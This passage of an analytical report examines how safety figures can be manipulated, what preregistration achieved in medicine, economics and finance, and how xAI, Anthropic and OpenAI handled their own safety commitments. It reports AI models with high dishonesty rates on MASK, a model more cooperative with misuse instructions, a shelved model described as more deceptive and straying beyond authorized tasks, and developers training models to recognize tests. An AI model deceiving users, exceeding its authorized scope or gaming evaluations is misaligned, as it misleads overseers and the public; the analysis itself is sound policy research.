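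| | Reaction strength and effort | Loss from misdirected effort | Average cost of manipulation | Total waste | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 2.0 |
| Rule A: fixed method | 0.80 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.8 |
| Rule B: coarser figure | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.126 | 3.0 |
| No figure published | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 | 4.0 |

Rule A quadruples the loss from overinvestment but cuts total waste by two-thirds and lets outsiders learn much more, so judging it by overinvestment alone would be misleading. Rule B almost eliminates overinvestment and has slightly less total waste than Rule A, but it leaves outsiders less certain than they would be without any rule.

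The choice between them depends on *v*, the value to society of removing one unit of uncertainty. Rule A is better than publishing nothing if *v* is above 0.05, and Rule B is better than publishing nothing only if *v* is above about 0.11. Rule A is better than Rule B at all values above 0.11, so Rule B is never the best choice in this example. Rule B makes sense only if nobody can enforce Rule A, and then it is better than both an unregulated figure and no figure if *v* is between about 0.11 and 0.42.

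The case for Rule A is stronger if markets provide too little safety. When a unit of effort is worth 1.0 to society instead of 0.2, total waste is 0.02 under Rule A, 0.41 under Rule B and 0.63 without a rule. At the higher value, the effort that looked like overinvestment is almost the right amount.

These results assume that Rule A ends manipulation completely. If it instead makes manipulation half as easy for every developer, so that *g* is 1 for three-quarters of them and 5 for the rest, outsiders trust the figure more and *b* rises to 0.64. This restores much of the reward for manipulating, and total waste falls only from 0.545 to 0.51. Even if manipulation becomes a quarter as easy, waste is still 0.42. Outsiders learn more in both cases, but most of the reduction in waste comes from eliminating the manipulation that remains.

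A reporting rule fixed in advance that required developers to publish every run would stop them from picking the best of ten versions. It would not stop a developer from training its model to recognize the test, and announcing the exact prompts months ahead would make that easier. A better rule would specify in advance how someone else will write new prompts after the developer has finished the model. Keeping the prompts secret, as MLCommons does, serves the same purpose.

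### Why a coarse figure is hard to sustain

Developers have a reason to break Rule B as soon as they have a good result. If a developer's system is 2 points safer than average, the coarse figure raises outsiders' estimate by 0.5 points on average. If the developer also published its precise internal result, and outsiders reacted to it as they did without a rule, the estimate would rise by 1 point.

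Every developer with an above-average precise result has the same reason to publish it. Outsiders would then assume that developers that published only the coarse figure were below average. If we ignore the information in the coarse figures, outsiders would estimate that these developers average about 8.9, compared with 10 for the whole industry. Developers with precise results between 8.9 and 10 would publish next, and so on. The industry would end up with the precise, manipulable figure and the waste of 0.545 that Rule B was meant to prevent. Companies that want to keep their earnings reports vague are similarly tempted to publish precise results.

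The law makes it harder to stop managers from disclosing more than a reporting rule allows. Luo (2022), in *Moral Hazard and the Corporate Information Environment*, observes that investors can sue a manager for hiding relevant information, so a company's board can force the manager to disclose it, but the board cannot force the manager to keep quiet about good news in the same way. An AI company that promised to publish only a coarse grade would break its promise by announcing a better, more precise result, but few customers would complain.

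A tester could solve the problem by never telling the developer its precise score, because the developer would then have nothing more to publish from that test. But the developer would also lose information that could help it fix its system, and it could still run a similar test of its own.

### Commitment by the people who use the figure

Instead of blurring the figure, the people who use it can commit to reacting less, as Frankel and Kartik advise.

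A single regulator could do better than Rule B by making a stronger commitment. Suppose the regulator is the only user of the figure and fixes its reaction at 0.25. Developers respond exactly as they do under Rule B, so total waste is again 0.126. But because the regulator still sees the precise figure, the average squared error of its estimates is about 2.4 instead of 3.0.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, if quality and gaming ability are unrelated, a regulator that cares only about accuracy should commit to reacting to the data at least 79% as strongly as it would without a commitment. Commitment can help much more if the people who are best at gaming also have the lowest quality. In one extreme case, reacting without a commitment leads to decisions hardly better than ignoring the data, while the right commitment leads to almost perfect ones. Frankel and Kartik think such a link is plausible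 among online sellers, because a seller who pays for fake reviews may also skimp on the product. Nobody has established whether careless AI developers are also the ones that manipulate most.

Competing customers cannot make this commitment, so Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government could intervene. For example, it could fix the weight given to test scores in its own purchasing rules, although that would not bind private buyers.

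Whoever computes the score could make the commitment instead. In a related model by Ian Ball, which Frankel and Kartik describe, an intermediary fixes how it combines several measurements into one number, and users then react to the number as they like. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) similarly finds that when evidence can be manipulated, a well-designed score works as well as the best possible arrangement in several important cases, even though the decision-maker has made no commitment. For AI, an independent tester with a fixed scoring formula could make this commitment without the agreement of thousands of customers.

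Commitment also matters when testing continues over time. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who keeps a worker on probation and chooses a new test at each moment. A bad worker can imitate a good one at a cost, which limits how intensively the employer can test. An employer who cannot commit usually chooses tests that can produce only passes, which lead to hiring, or only failures, which lead to firing. An employer who can commit keeps the test the same throughout, even when almost certain about the worker. A regulator that monitors a model after release might likewise do better with a fixed schedule than by relaxing its tests as it grows more confident.

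### Tests that allow for manipulation

A tester who cannot prevent manipulation may still be able to design a test that accounts for it. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) uses the example of car emissions, where some manufacturers installed software that reduced emissions only during official tests. In the model, a regulator wants to approve every car that meets the true standard and no others, while manufacturers can pay to make a car look cleaner than it is, with larger deceptions costing more.

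The best test has a pass mark above the true standard. Suppose a safety regulator wants to approve models whose true score is at least 90, approval is worth $10 million to a developer, and faking each point costs $2 million. The regulator sets the pass mark at 95. A developer whose model truly scores 90 can just afford the $10 million needed to fake the missing 5 points. A developer whose model truly scores 89 would have to spend $12 million to gain $10 million, so it does not try. The regulator therefore approves every model with a true score of at least 90 and no others.

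This test relies on manipulation, because developers with true scores between 90 and 95 all have to fake higher scores to pass, and the regulator wants them to. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification*. A pass mark of 90 would be worse, because developers with true scores from 85 to 90 would also fake higher scores and be approved.

If faking is cheaper, the regulator may be unable to set the pass mark high enough to prevent it. Suppose each point costs only $500,000 and the scale ends at 100. Even with the pass mark at 100, a developer with a true score of 89 could pass by spending $5.5 million. To discourage this, the regulator has to give the model a 45% chance of approval if the developer reports its true score, so that the developer gains as much from honesty as from cheating. Models that score between 80 and 90 get some chance of approval, and those below 80 get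 none. If faking is cheaper still, the regulator also has to reject some models that deserve approval.

Tools that detect manipulation help most in these cases. With them, the regulator can issue several grades, each of which loses value as evidence of manipulation accumulates, so cheating leaves developers with a less valuable grade. When faking takes no money or effort, the test provides useful information only if manipulation can be detected.

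The approach has two weaknesses for AI. First, the regulator must know how much manipulation costs, and the main problem in the numerical example was that outsiders cannot see how this cost differs between developers. If some could fake a point for $500,000 and others only for $2 million, no single pass mark would suit both. Second, the test serves the regulator rather than society as a whole. An earlier version of *Test Design under Falsification* warned that developers' spending on manipulation could be large, and that a test immune to falsification would leave the tested party better off.

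### When discretion motivates more effort

Luo's model instead supports letting managers publish good news and hide bad news. In the model, a manager can work to make it more likely that the company will have a valuable but risky long-term project. If the project goes ahead, evidence of its value may become available. Investors cannot tell whether a silent company has no project or a bad one. Luo finds that the manager works hardest under this policy.

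Suppose a manager's effort gives the company a 50% chance of having a project, and the project is equally likely to turn out to be worth $30 million or −$10 million. Having no project adds nothing to the company's value.

If managers must publish, investors value a company with a project at $10 million on average and a silent company at zero, because silence means it has no project. Having a project therefore raises the share value by $10 million. If managers can choose, those with a bad project stay silent. Investors then value every silent company at about −$3.3 million, because a third of them are hiding a loss. The average share value is now $13.3 million for companies with a project and −$3.3 million for those without one, so having a project raises it by $16.7 million.

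Half of this increase comes from protecting managers with failed projects from part of the loss. The other half comes from punishing managers who did nothing, since they share the suspicion that falls on companies that don't report.

A safety research programme resembles such a project in some ways. A developer might try an expensive new method of making models honest, knowing that it could fail. If the developer must publish every failure, it may prefer not to try. The original safety example has no risk of failure, because effort there always raises the figure.

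The result rests on several assumptions:

- The evidence is true. Managers can hide a bad result but cannot manipulate a good one, whereas manipulation caused most of the waste in the safety example.
- Investors cannot always tell that a company has no project. If they could, and managers' pay rose in proportion to the share price, disclosure rules would have no effect on effort. If pay rose faster than the share price, full disclosure would motivate managers best.
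- More effort is always good for the company. In the safety example with a low social value of effort, a stronger incentive would make overinvestment worse.

Discretion also has drawbacks in Luo's own model. Managers who can choose between projects may prefer one with a lower average value and a wider range of outcomes, as in Guttman and Meng's model. Luo proposes requiring managers to disclose large losses and letting them decide whether to disclose anything else. In a version of the model where the company pays for the research, discretion can also lead it to spend too much on research if investors would otherwise have been fairly well informed.

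The studies Luo reviews offer some support for both sides. In the United States, companies followed by more analysts produced fewer patents, and investment was lower at companies that had to report more often. Across 29 countries, however, greater transparency was associated with more innovation. Luo suggests that American companies could already make credible claims, so more transparency mainly reduced their discretion, whereas companies elsewhere gained a way to prove their claims. AI developers are probably closer to the second group, because outsiders still have few ways to check most safety claims.

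## What advance reporting rules achieved in medicine, research and finance

Medicine, economics and finance have all used rules that fix part of a report before anyone knows the results. Such a rule could reduce manipulation and lead organizations to invest better, but it may do only one of these. In the numerical example, Rule A ended manipulation but raised overinvestment. Researchers measured manipulation in drug trials and economics experiments, and investment in studies of company forecasts.

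### Registering drug trials

A drug trial usually records many outcomes for each patient, such as heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. Suppose a drug does nothing and the researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes. By the usual statistical standard, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, so there is a 22% chance that at least one will. Researchers who pick the main outcome after seeing the results can report that one as a success.

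Trial registration makes selective reporting harder. Researchers record a trial's design, who can take part, and its primary and secondary outcomes in a public, time-stamped database. The primary outcome is the one they will use to judge the treatment. A 1997 US law created one such database, ClinicalTrials.gov. In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made registration a condition of publication. According to *Forty years of changes in scientific publishing*, it did so because authors could choose whichever outcomes turned out to be significant.

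*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which had been registered before publication, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 to 2012, all of which had been registered, only 2 (8%) did.

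Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If their researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome at the end, the share of successes might have been about the same as before 2000. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not identify a primary outcome.

Sorting Kaplan and Irvin's trials by type of outcome shows that differences in what they measured do not explain the fall. Most of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events, which are harder to improve, while about half of the earlier ones measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery.

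| Primary outcome | Trials finding a benefit, published before 2000 | Trials finding a benefit, published 2000–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks and similar events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Measurements such as blood pressure or artery width | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop in positive results. Trials compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods, and companies' involvement should have produced more positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had taken a more direct part in running the trials. Because every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call the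 link causal.

The trial dates are another reason for caution. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law, so they must have registered partway through, and none of them found a benefit. Registration may have stopped their researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it cannot have shaped the original designs. Low success rates are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 of them and found that 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

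The comparison covers only what researchers reported, so it doesn't show whether registration led anyone to study better drugs. Honest reports can still improve decisions outside the laboratory. One of the 25 trials, part of the Women's Health Initiative, found that a hormone treatment increased heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis that estimated the study returned about $140 for every dollar spent on it.

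### Trials that changed their promised outcomes

Registration works only if researchers then report what they promised. The COMPare project at the University of Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every promised outcome and declare any change. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared each published report with the trial's earlier protocol or registry entry and accepted any change that the researchers had declared.

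Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies between the outcomes researchers had promised to report and those they reported. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes they had promised, and 13 trials left out at least one primary outcome. Researchers reported only 55% of the 818 promised secondary outcomes and added 365 new ones without disclosing that they were new.

A discrepancy can have an innocent cause, such as authors dropping a minor outcome to save space. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge motives, but they cite a 2015 review of 27 similar studies. In the typical study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. The eight studies that checked whether these discrepancies made results look more significant found that they did in half the trials.

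The project sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and they published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, and the *New England Journal* told the researchers that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report. The journals mostly did not enforce the rule, even though there was a public record of what the trials had promised. Checking each trial also took between one and seven hours.

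These results don't contradict Kaplan and Irvin's. A registry works most easily for a heart trial with a well-known primary outcome, because anyone can look up what the researchers registered. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, authors correctly reported 96% of their primary outcomes but only 47% of their secondary ones. Similarly, an AI company could report its headline harmful-answer rate exactly as promised while quietly dropping less prominent tests.

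### Registration and detailed plans in economics

Economists register experiments too, but their main registry requires little detail. Researchers can attach a *pre-analysis plan*, which states which hypotheses they will test and exactly how, but they don't have to. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) could therefore separate the effect of registering from the effect of writing a plan.

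One study collected 15,992 results from 314 articles on randomized experiments, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of these experiments before the experiments ended, 44 with a plan and 39 without.

By convention, a result is statistically significant if the estimated effect is at least 1.96 times its standard error. Researchers who adjust their analysis until the result crosses that threshold are *p-hacking*, which leaves too many results just above the threshold and too few just below it, much like the restaurant scores that bunched at 90. Journals that prefer significant results can produce the same pattern, so researchers can't tell the two causes apart from this pattern alone.

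Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of results within half a unit of the significance threshold that were on the significant side. That share differed by only about 2 percentage points between registered and unregistered experiments, which could easily be chance. Among registered experiments, however, it was about 10 percentage points lower for those with a plan than for those without. Significant results were also about 2.1 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones among registered experiments without a plan, compared with 1.4 times among those with a plan.

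Registration alone may have achieved so little because it committed researchers to so little. Some entries named an outcome as vague as "health outcomes", and about a third of the results in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration had not described. Only 29 of the experiments were registered before they started, so many researchers could have seen some of their data before registering. Evidence from medicine is mixed. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished 2015 study by Fang and Humphreys that found no change in clustering near the thresholds after medical journals began requiring registration. They also cite a 2022 study by Oostrom that found registration requirements reduced the tendency of drug trials to favour their sponsors.

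The finding on plans is weaker than it first appears. Experiments with a plan had fewer just-significant results than registered experiments without one, but not significantly fewer than unregistered experiments. Perhaps the researchers who registered without a plan were unusually prone to p-hacking, and the plans themselves did little. The difference also disappeared at the looser 10% threshold for significance. The plan Brodeur and colleagues had posted for their own study did not cover this comparison, which they call exploratory.

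They also warn that compulsory plans might not have the same effect. Researchers who voluntarily write a detailed plan may already be more careful, and others might respond to a requirement with plans too vague to constrain them. An AI developer could do the same by committing to publish "results on relevant safety tests".

Psychology also uses *registered reports*, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the researchers run the study. An impressive result then does not improve their chances of publication, and Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that such articles report more negative findings. Registered reports could therefore reduce both manipulation and the wasteful pursuit of impressive results. AI has no obvious equivalent, because a customer can hardly agree to buy a model before seeing how safe it is. A government could come closer by paying for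 a safety test regardless of the score.

All of this evidence covers how researchers analysed and published their experiments, not what they invested in or whether they chose better questions. Plans also take time to prepare, which is hardest on researchers with few assistants.

### Companies that commit to forecasts

Many companies publish forecasts of their own earnings, and those that do so regularly have in effect agreed to publish before they know whether the news will be good. This commitment is much looser than a drug trial's, because managers write the forecasts and have some influence over the earnings that investors will compare with them.

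Davis and colleagues found that companies committed to earnings forecasts allocated capital more efficiently and made more profitable use of their investment opportunities. Theory predicts this result if a commitment to publish disciplines managers. But companies choose whether to commit, and capable managers may both forecast willingly and invest well, in which case the better investment would reflect their skill rather than the forecasts.

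Davis and colleagues controlled for other known influences on investment and for fixed differences between companies, which in effect compares each company with itself over time. They also adjusted for the fact that companies do not decide to commit at random, and the result held. The comparison over time removes lasting differences between companies, but not the effect of a change of management that improves both forecasting and investment. The adjustment for the decision to commit handles such changes only if its assumptions about why companies commit are right. The evidence for an association is therefore stronger than the evidence for a causal effect.

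Two other studies suggest that the association is less general. Ali, Fan and Li (2018) studied forecasts of capital spending, such as spending on buildings and machinery. Companies with more debt and weaker credit were more likely to publish these forecasts and stayed closer to them. Companies that published them paid lower interest margins on loans and invested more efficiently. Ali and colleagues found no similar results for earnings forecasts. A likely reason is that a spending forecast commits managers to an action that lenders care about, whereas an earnings forecast only predicts a result.

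*Management Forecasts and Investment Efficiency* (Fan, Jia and Wang, 2026) uses a change in the law, which gives stronger evidence about cause. Canadian mining companies had to include forecasts in their technical reports until 2011, when regulators exempted companies with revenues above certain thresholds. The paper measures how closely investment followed Tobin's *q*, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Efficient companies invest more when the ratio is high. Investment followed *q* more closely after the exemption, so the compulsory forecasts had apparently made investment less efficient.

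Their further evidence suggests three reasons: without the forecasts, managers learned more from share prices, felt less pressure to produce short-term results, and faced less pressure from competitors. The conflict with Davis and colleagues may come from the difference between voluntary and mandatory forecasting. Companies that benefit from forecasting can commit to it without a law, so a requirement mainly affects the others. The exempted companies were also the larger ones, and smaller companies might have responded differently.

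All three studies measure investment. Davis and colleagues controlled for the quality of companies' financial reports, so their result compares companies whose reports are similarly reliable. It doesn't show whether forecasts reduced manipulation. Managers who have promised a number might even have more reason to manipulate earnings to reach it.

### Rules for AI systems that change within months

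A drug stays the same from registration to the end of the trial, but AI models stay current for much less time. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. A rule that names one model and one test may be out of date after one use.

A rule can instead describe which future models it will cover. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) deals with researchers who can get the result they want by choosing among language models and settings. The team first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, it registered the data, the configurations, the rules for excluding answers and the thresholds that would count as hacking. It also committed to test every mid-tier conversational model in a public catalogue that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released later, except smaller and special-purpose versions.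 Six models qualified, and the team tested them all. It could not have known the results when it registered the plan because the models did not exist yet.

But those researchers did not build the six models. Unlike a drug company testing a pill, a developer that took the same approach could train its next model on the registered test, so it would still need an outsider to write new prompts.

Developers also replace their tests. OpenAI, for example, replaced older tests because they had become too easy. A developer that designs the new test after seeing how its model behaves can choose tasks that suit the model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes in its checklist a public plan, dated before anyone builds the test, that states what the test will measure and how its designers will select or exclude tasks. Such a plan would commit the developer to those choices before the questions could be written.

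Some choices will still come up after preregistration, and in AI they can matter a great deal. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety results, found that the choice of scoring method can create an apparent safety effect or reverse it. It calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. It also uses *specification curve analysis*, a method from other sciences in which researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis and show how much the result depends on which one they choose. A developer that had to change its grader could publish the scores from both the old and new graders. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists other choices that can affect results, including the model, the wording of prompts and the settings that control how random the model's answers are.

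Someone also has to check promptly that developers follow the rule. When medical journals published COMPare's correction letters, they took a median of 99 days, about the time between Anthropic's two releases. A correction that slow would often concern a model that customers were already replacing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and one person coded it, but Navaie estimates that the true share of papers citing such a check is unlikely to exceed 28%.

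The finance evidence carries over less well to AI. Investors can compare an earnings forecast with actual earnings within months, and that comparison could discipline managers. Outsiders cannot make a similar comparison for most AI safety figures because they never observe underlying safety. Driverless cars are the closest exception, since an operator could forecast its injury crashes per million miles for the coming year and anyone could then check the forecast against the crash reports it has to file.

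## What happened to AI companies' own advance rules

AI companies have made rules for themselves in advance, mostly about what they will do if a test result is bad. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve published safety frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. One element the frameworks share is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm and the company would need new safeguards.

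The record since 2025 is mixed. xAI released models that exceeded its own limit, and the company later stopped using that limit. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development. OpenAI held back a model that had done badly in the company's own tests.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework and promised an updated version within three months, but the update took six. The August version allowed xAI to release a model only if the model kept "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025).

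MASK uses 1,000 questions to compare a model's answers under pressure with its beliefs. xAI counts an answer as a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts them. Its honesty score is 100% minus the dishonesty rate, so dodging a question counts as honest. A model with a dishonesty rate of 49% therefore did not necessarily tell the truth the other 51% of the time.

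Six days after setting the limit, xAI reported a dishonesty rate far above it, 71.9%, in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). The company argued that this was not a serious concern because it had built the model for programming and did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. But xAI also wrote in the card that it ran most of its usual safety tests on the model because people could use it for general chat. As written, the limit made no exception for programming tools, and xAI did not mention the limit in the card.

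In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies, objected that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own than with one that only chats. The objection is reasonable, since a programming agent could lie about whether its code works. But xAI ran the test without the software that lets the model act as an agent, so the 71.9% figure is weak evidence either way about how the model behaves as one.

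xAI suggested a cause that fits the multitasking problem. Its safety training taught the model to answer every request that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited, and this may have made the model readier to go along with a request for a false statement.

The next breach came without an exemption. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not. xAI offered customers both modes. It found that adding a short instruction to answer truthfully cut the rates to 21% and 54%. In its August framework, xAI had written that it instructed its models not to deceive users. In the model card, it wrote in one place that it had implemented such an instruction and in another that the released model's standing instructions did not include one.

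xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, gives 49% for the version that reasons first and 46% for the one that does not. Gallagher calls the 49% an honesty rate, but it is a dishonesty rate, like every other MASK score that xAI reported. The difference decides whether the model passed. By xAI's formula, an honesty rate of 49% would mean a dishonesty rate of 51%, which is over the limit.

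### What a score just under the limit can show

A score of 49% passes the rule as xAI wrote it, but it is weak evidence that the model lies less than half the time in situations like those in the test. With 1,000 questions, the score has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 52%. A model with a true rate of 51% would score below 50% about a quarter of the time. If a developer tested five versions with that rate and the results were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be about three in four.

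A stricter rule would allow for this by requiring a score of about 47.4% or less, so that a tester could be 95% confident that the true rate is below 50%. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 would fail that rule, and the other version would pass.

A score of 49% also cannot show that a company manipulated its result. Researchers could tell that a suspicious number of Los Angeles restaurants scored exactly 90 because they had thousands of scores to compare. xAI published only a handful. It had also released Grok 4 Fast even though one mode scored 63%, so it had little need to push another model's score just below the threshold.

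The limit left plenty of room for xAI's models to get worse. Grok 4 scored 43% and Grok 4.1 scored 46% or 49%, and the rise to 49% is larger than chance would usually produce. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI published the August framework along with its first model card, which covered Grok 4. When the company chose the limit, it therefore almost certainly knew that its main model would pass.

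xAI's framework contained another numerical limit, which was similarly open to interpretation. Models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry in an internal test. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI reported that its filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions when users asked them plainly, and 20% when the questions included an attack designed to get past the filter. The model might still refuse some of the questions that the filter missed. But the limit did not specify whether xAI had to count questions that came with an attack, so outsiders could not tell whether 20% was a breach.

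### How the limit disappeared

In December 2025, xAI (2025) revised the framework to comply with SB 53, California's new AI transparency law, and kept the MASK limit. It also adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. xAI's earlier definition required more than 100 deaths or the same amount of damage.

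xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card*, published in April 2026, then reported results from what the company called a modified version of MASK, without explaining the modification. It listed a 27% dishonesty rate for Grok 4.20 beside 43% for Grok 4, the same figure xAI had reported on the original test. Readers could not tell whether the two rates came from the same test.

xAI gave no score at all for the version of Grok 4.20 in which several agents work together, because MASK has to replace the instructions that those agents depend on. The limit did not cover a case in which the test could not run.

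The company thought the model might have become more honest because it followed instructions better. The same improvement also made it more cooperative when standing instructions encouraged misuse. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of these test scenarios, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4.

In June 2026, xAI (2026) published another framework, whose sections on risk and release decisions do not mention MASK or set any numerical limit. The company now releases a model if it judges the risks acceptable, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the dishonesty rate as an indicator "rather than a pass/fail result".

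Grok 4.5's rate was 0.67% under the new grading, which ignores obvious role-play. xAI has not published results under both gradings for any one model, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the fall from 27% came from the change in grading.

| Model | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning / not reasoning | MASK | 47% / 63% |
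| Grok 4.1, reasoning / not reasoning | MASK | 49% / 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | Regraded MASK | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | Regraded MASK | 1.90% |

There are reasonable arguments for dropping the limit. It was lenient, and critics doubted that MASK measured anything close to catastrophic risk. A company using its judgment can also consider evidence that no single score captures, such as what expert testers found. But outsiders could see that 71.9% was above the 50% limit, and they have no similar way to tell whether a company has broken a promise to use its judgment.

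### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy committed the company to put specified safeguards in place if a model reached a specified level of capability, and to pause if it could not do so. One such level was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

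Under a rule of this kind, a company's interpretation of a test can cost it a lot of money. If the evidence on a new model is ambiguous and the company concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, it has to pay for safeguards or stop work while its competitors continue. If it wrongly concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold, most of the harm falls on other people.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, described this effect from inside the company. According to Gallagher, he wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. He was explaining why the company had changed the policy, which gave him a reason to stress the old version's faults, but he also had a reason not to admit that the company's findings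 might have been biased.

Anthropic had found one way to reduce the pressure. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without determining whether the model had reached the weapons threshold, because it could not rule that out. This works when the safeguards are not too burdensome, but a company is less likely to pause development over the same kind of uncertainty.

In February 2026 Anthropic released the third version of the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety requirements. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

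In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for new models will not tolerate commitments that reduce returns. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's policy failed because its requirements applied to no other company, not because they were wrong. Kaplan and the critics agree that competition made the promise hard to keep, but Kaplan used this to justify removing it, while Gallagher used it to argue for binding rules on every company.

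The revision could make Anthropic more honest about its findings, because a company that loses less by admitting that its model is dangerous has less reason to deny it. This is an argument for separating the promise to measure and report a capability from the promise to stop because of it, which the old policy combined. But an honest finding then forces the company to do less.

Gallagher also criticizes the Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53. It defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy has no legal force. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the compliance document, because it requires so little. Any company has an incentive to promise little in such a document, since a detailed promise gives a regulator more to enforce.

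### METR's review and Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy still contains thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. The company reaches that threshold if it observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. A developer whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before its safety work is ready.

In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Using internal data, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the extra speed probably came from AI helping with the research.

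On November 10, five days after METR published that assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's estimate suggests that some of the speed-up had already happened. Both positions can be right, because METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, which may not be the quantity in Anthropic's threshold. Because it relied on expectations, the company did not have to determine how much its current models had contributed.

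A securities filing is an unusual place to report a safety finding, but a useful one because American investors can sue over a materially false statement in it. A mistake in a voluntary risk report usually causes a company only embarrassment.

METR's work is the clearest case here of an outsider correcting a company's own account of its risks. METR could do this because Anthropic let it see internal data. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see.

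### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but on September 28 Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

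In this case, a bad result set the developer back without customers first having to react to a published score. The replacement came little more than a month after the planned date, a moderate delay but a significant one in a market where several companies release leading models each season. The case therefore counts against the most cynical view of internal testing, that a company always finds a reason to release.

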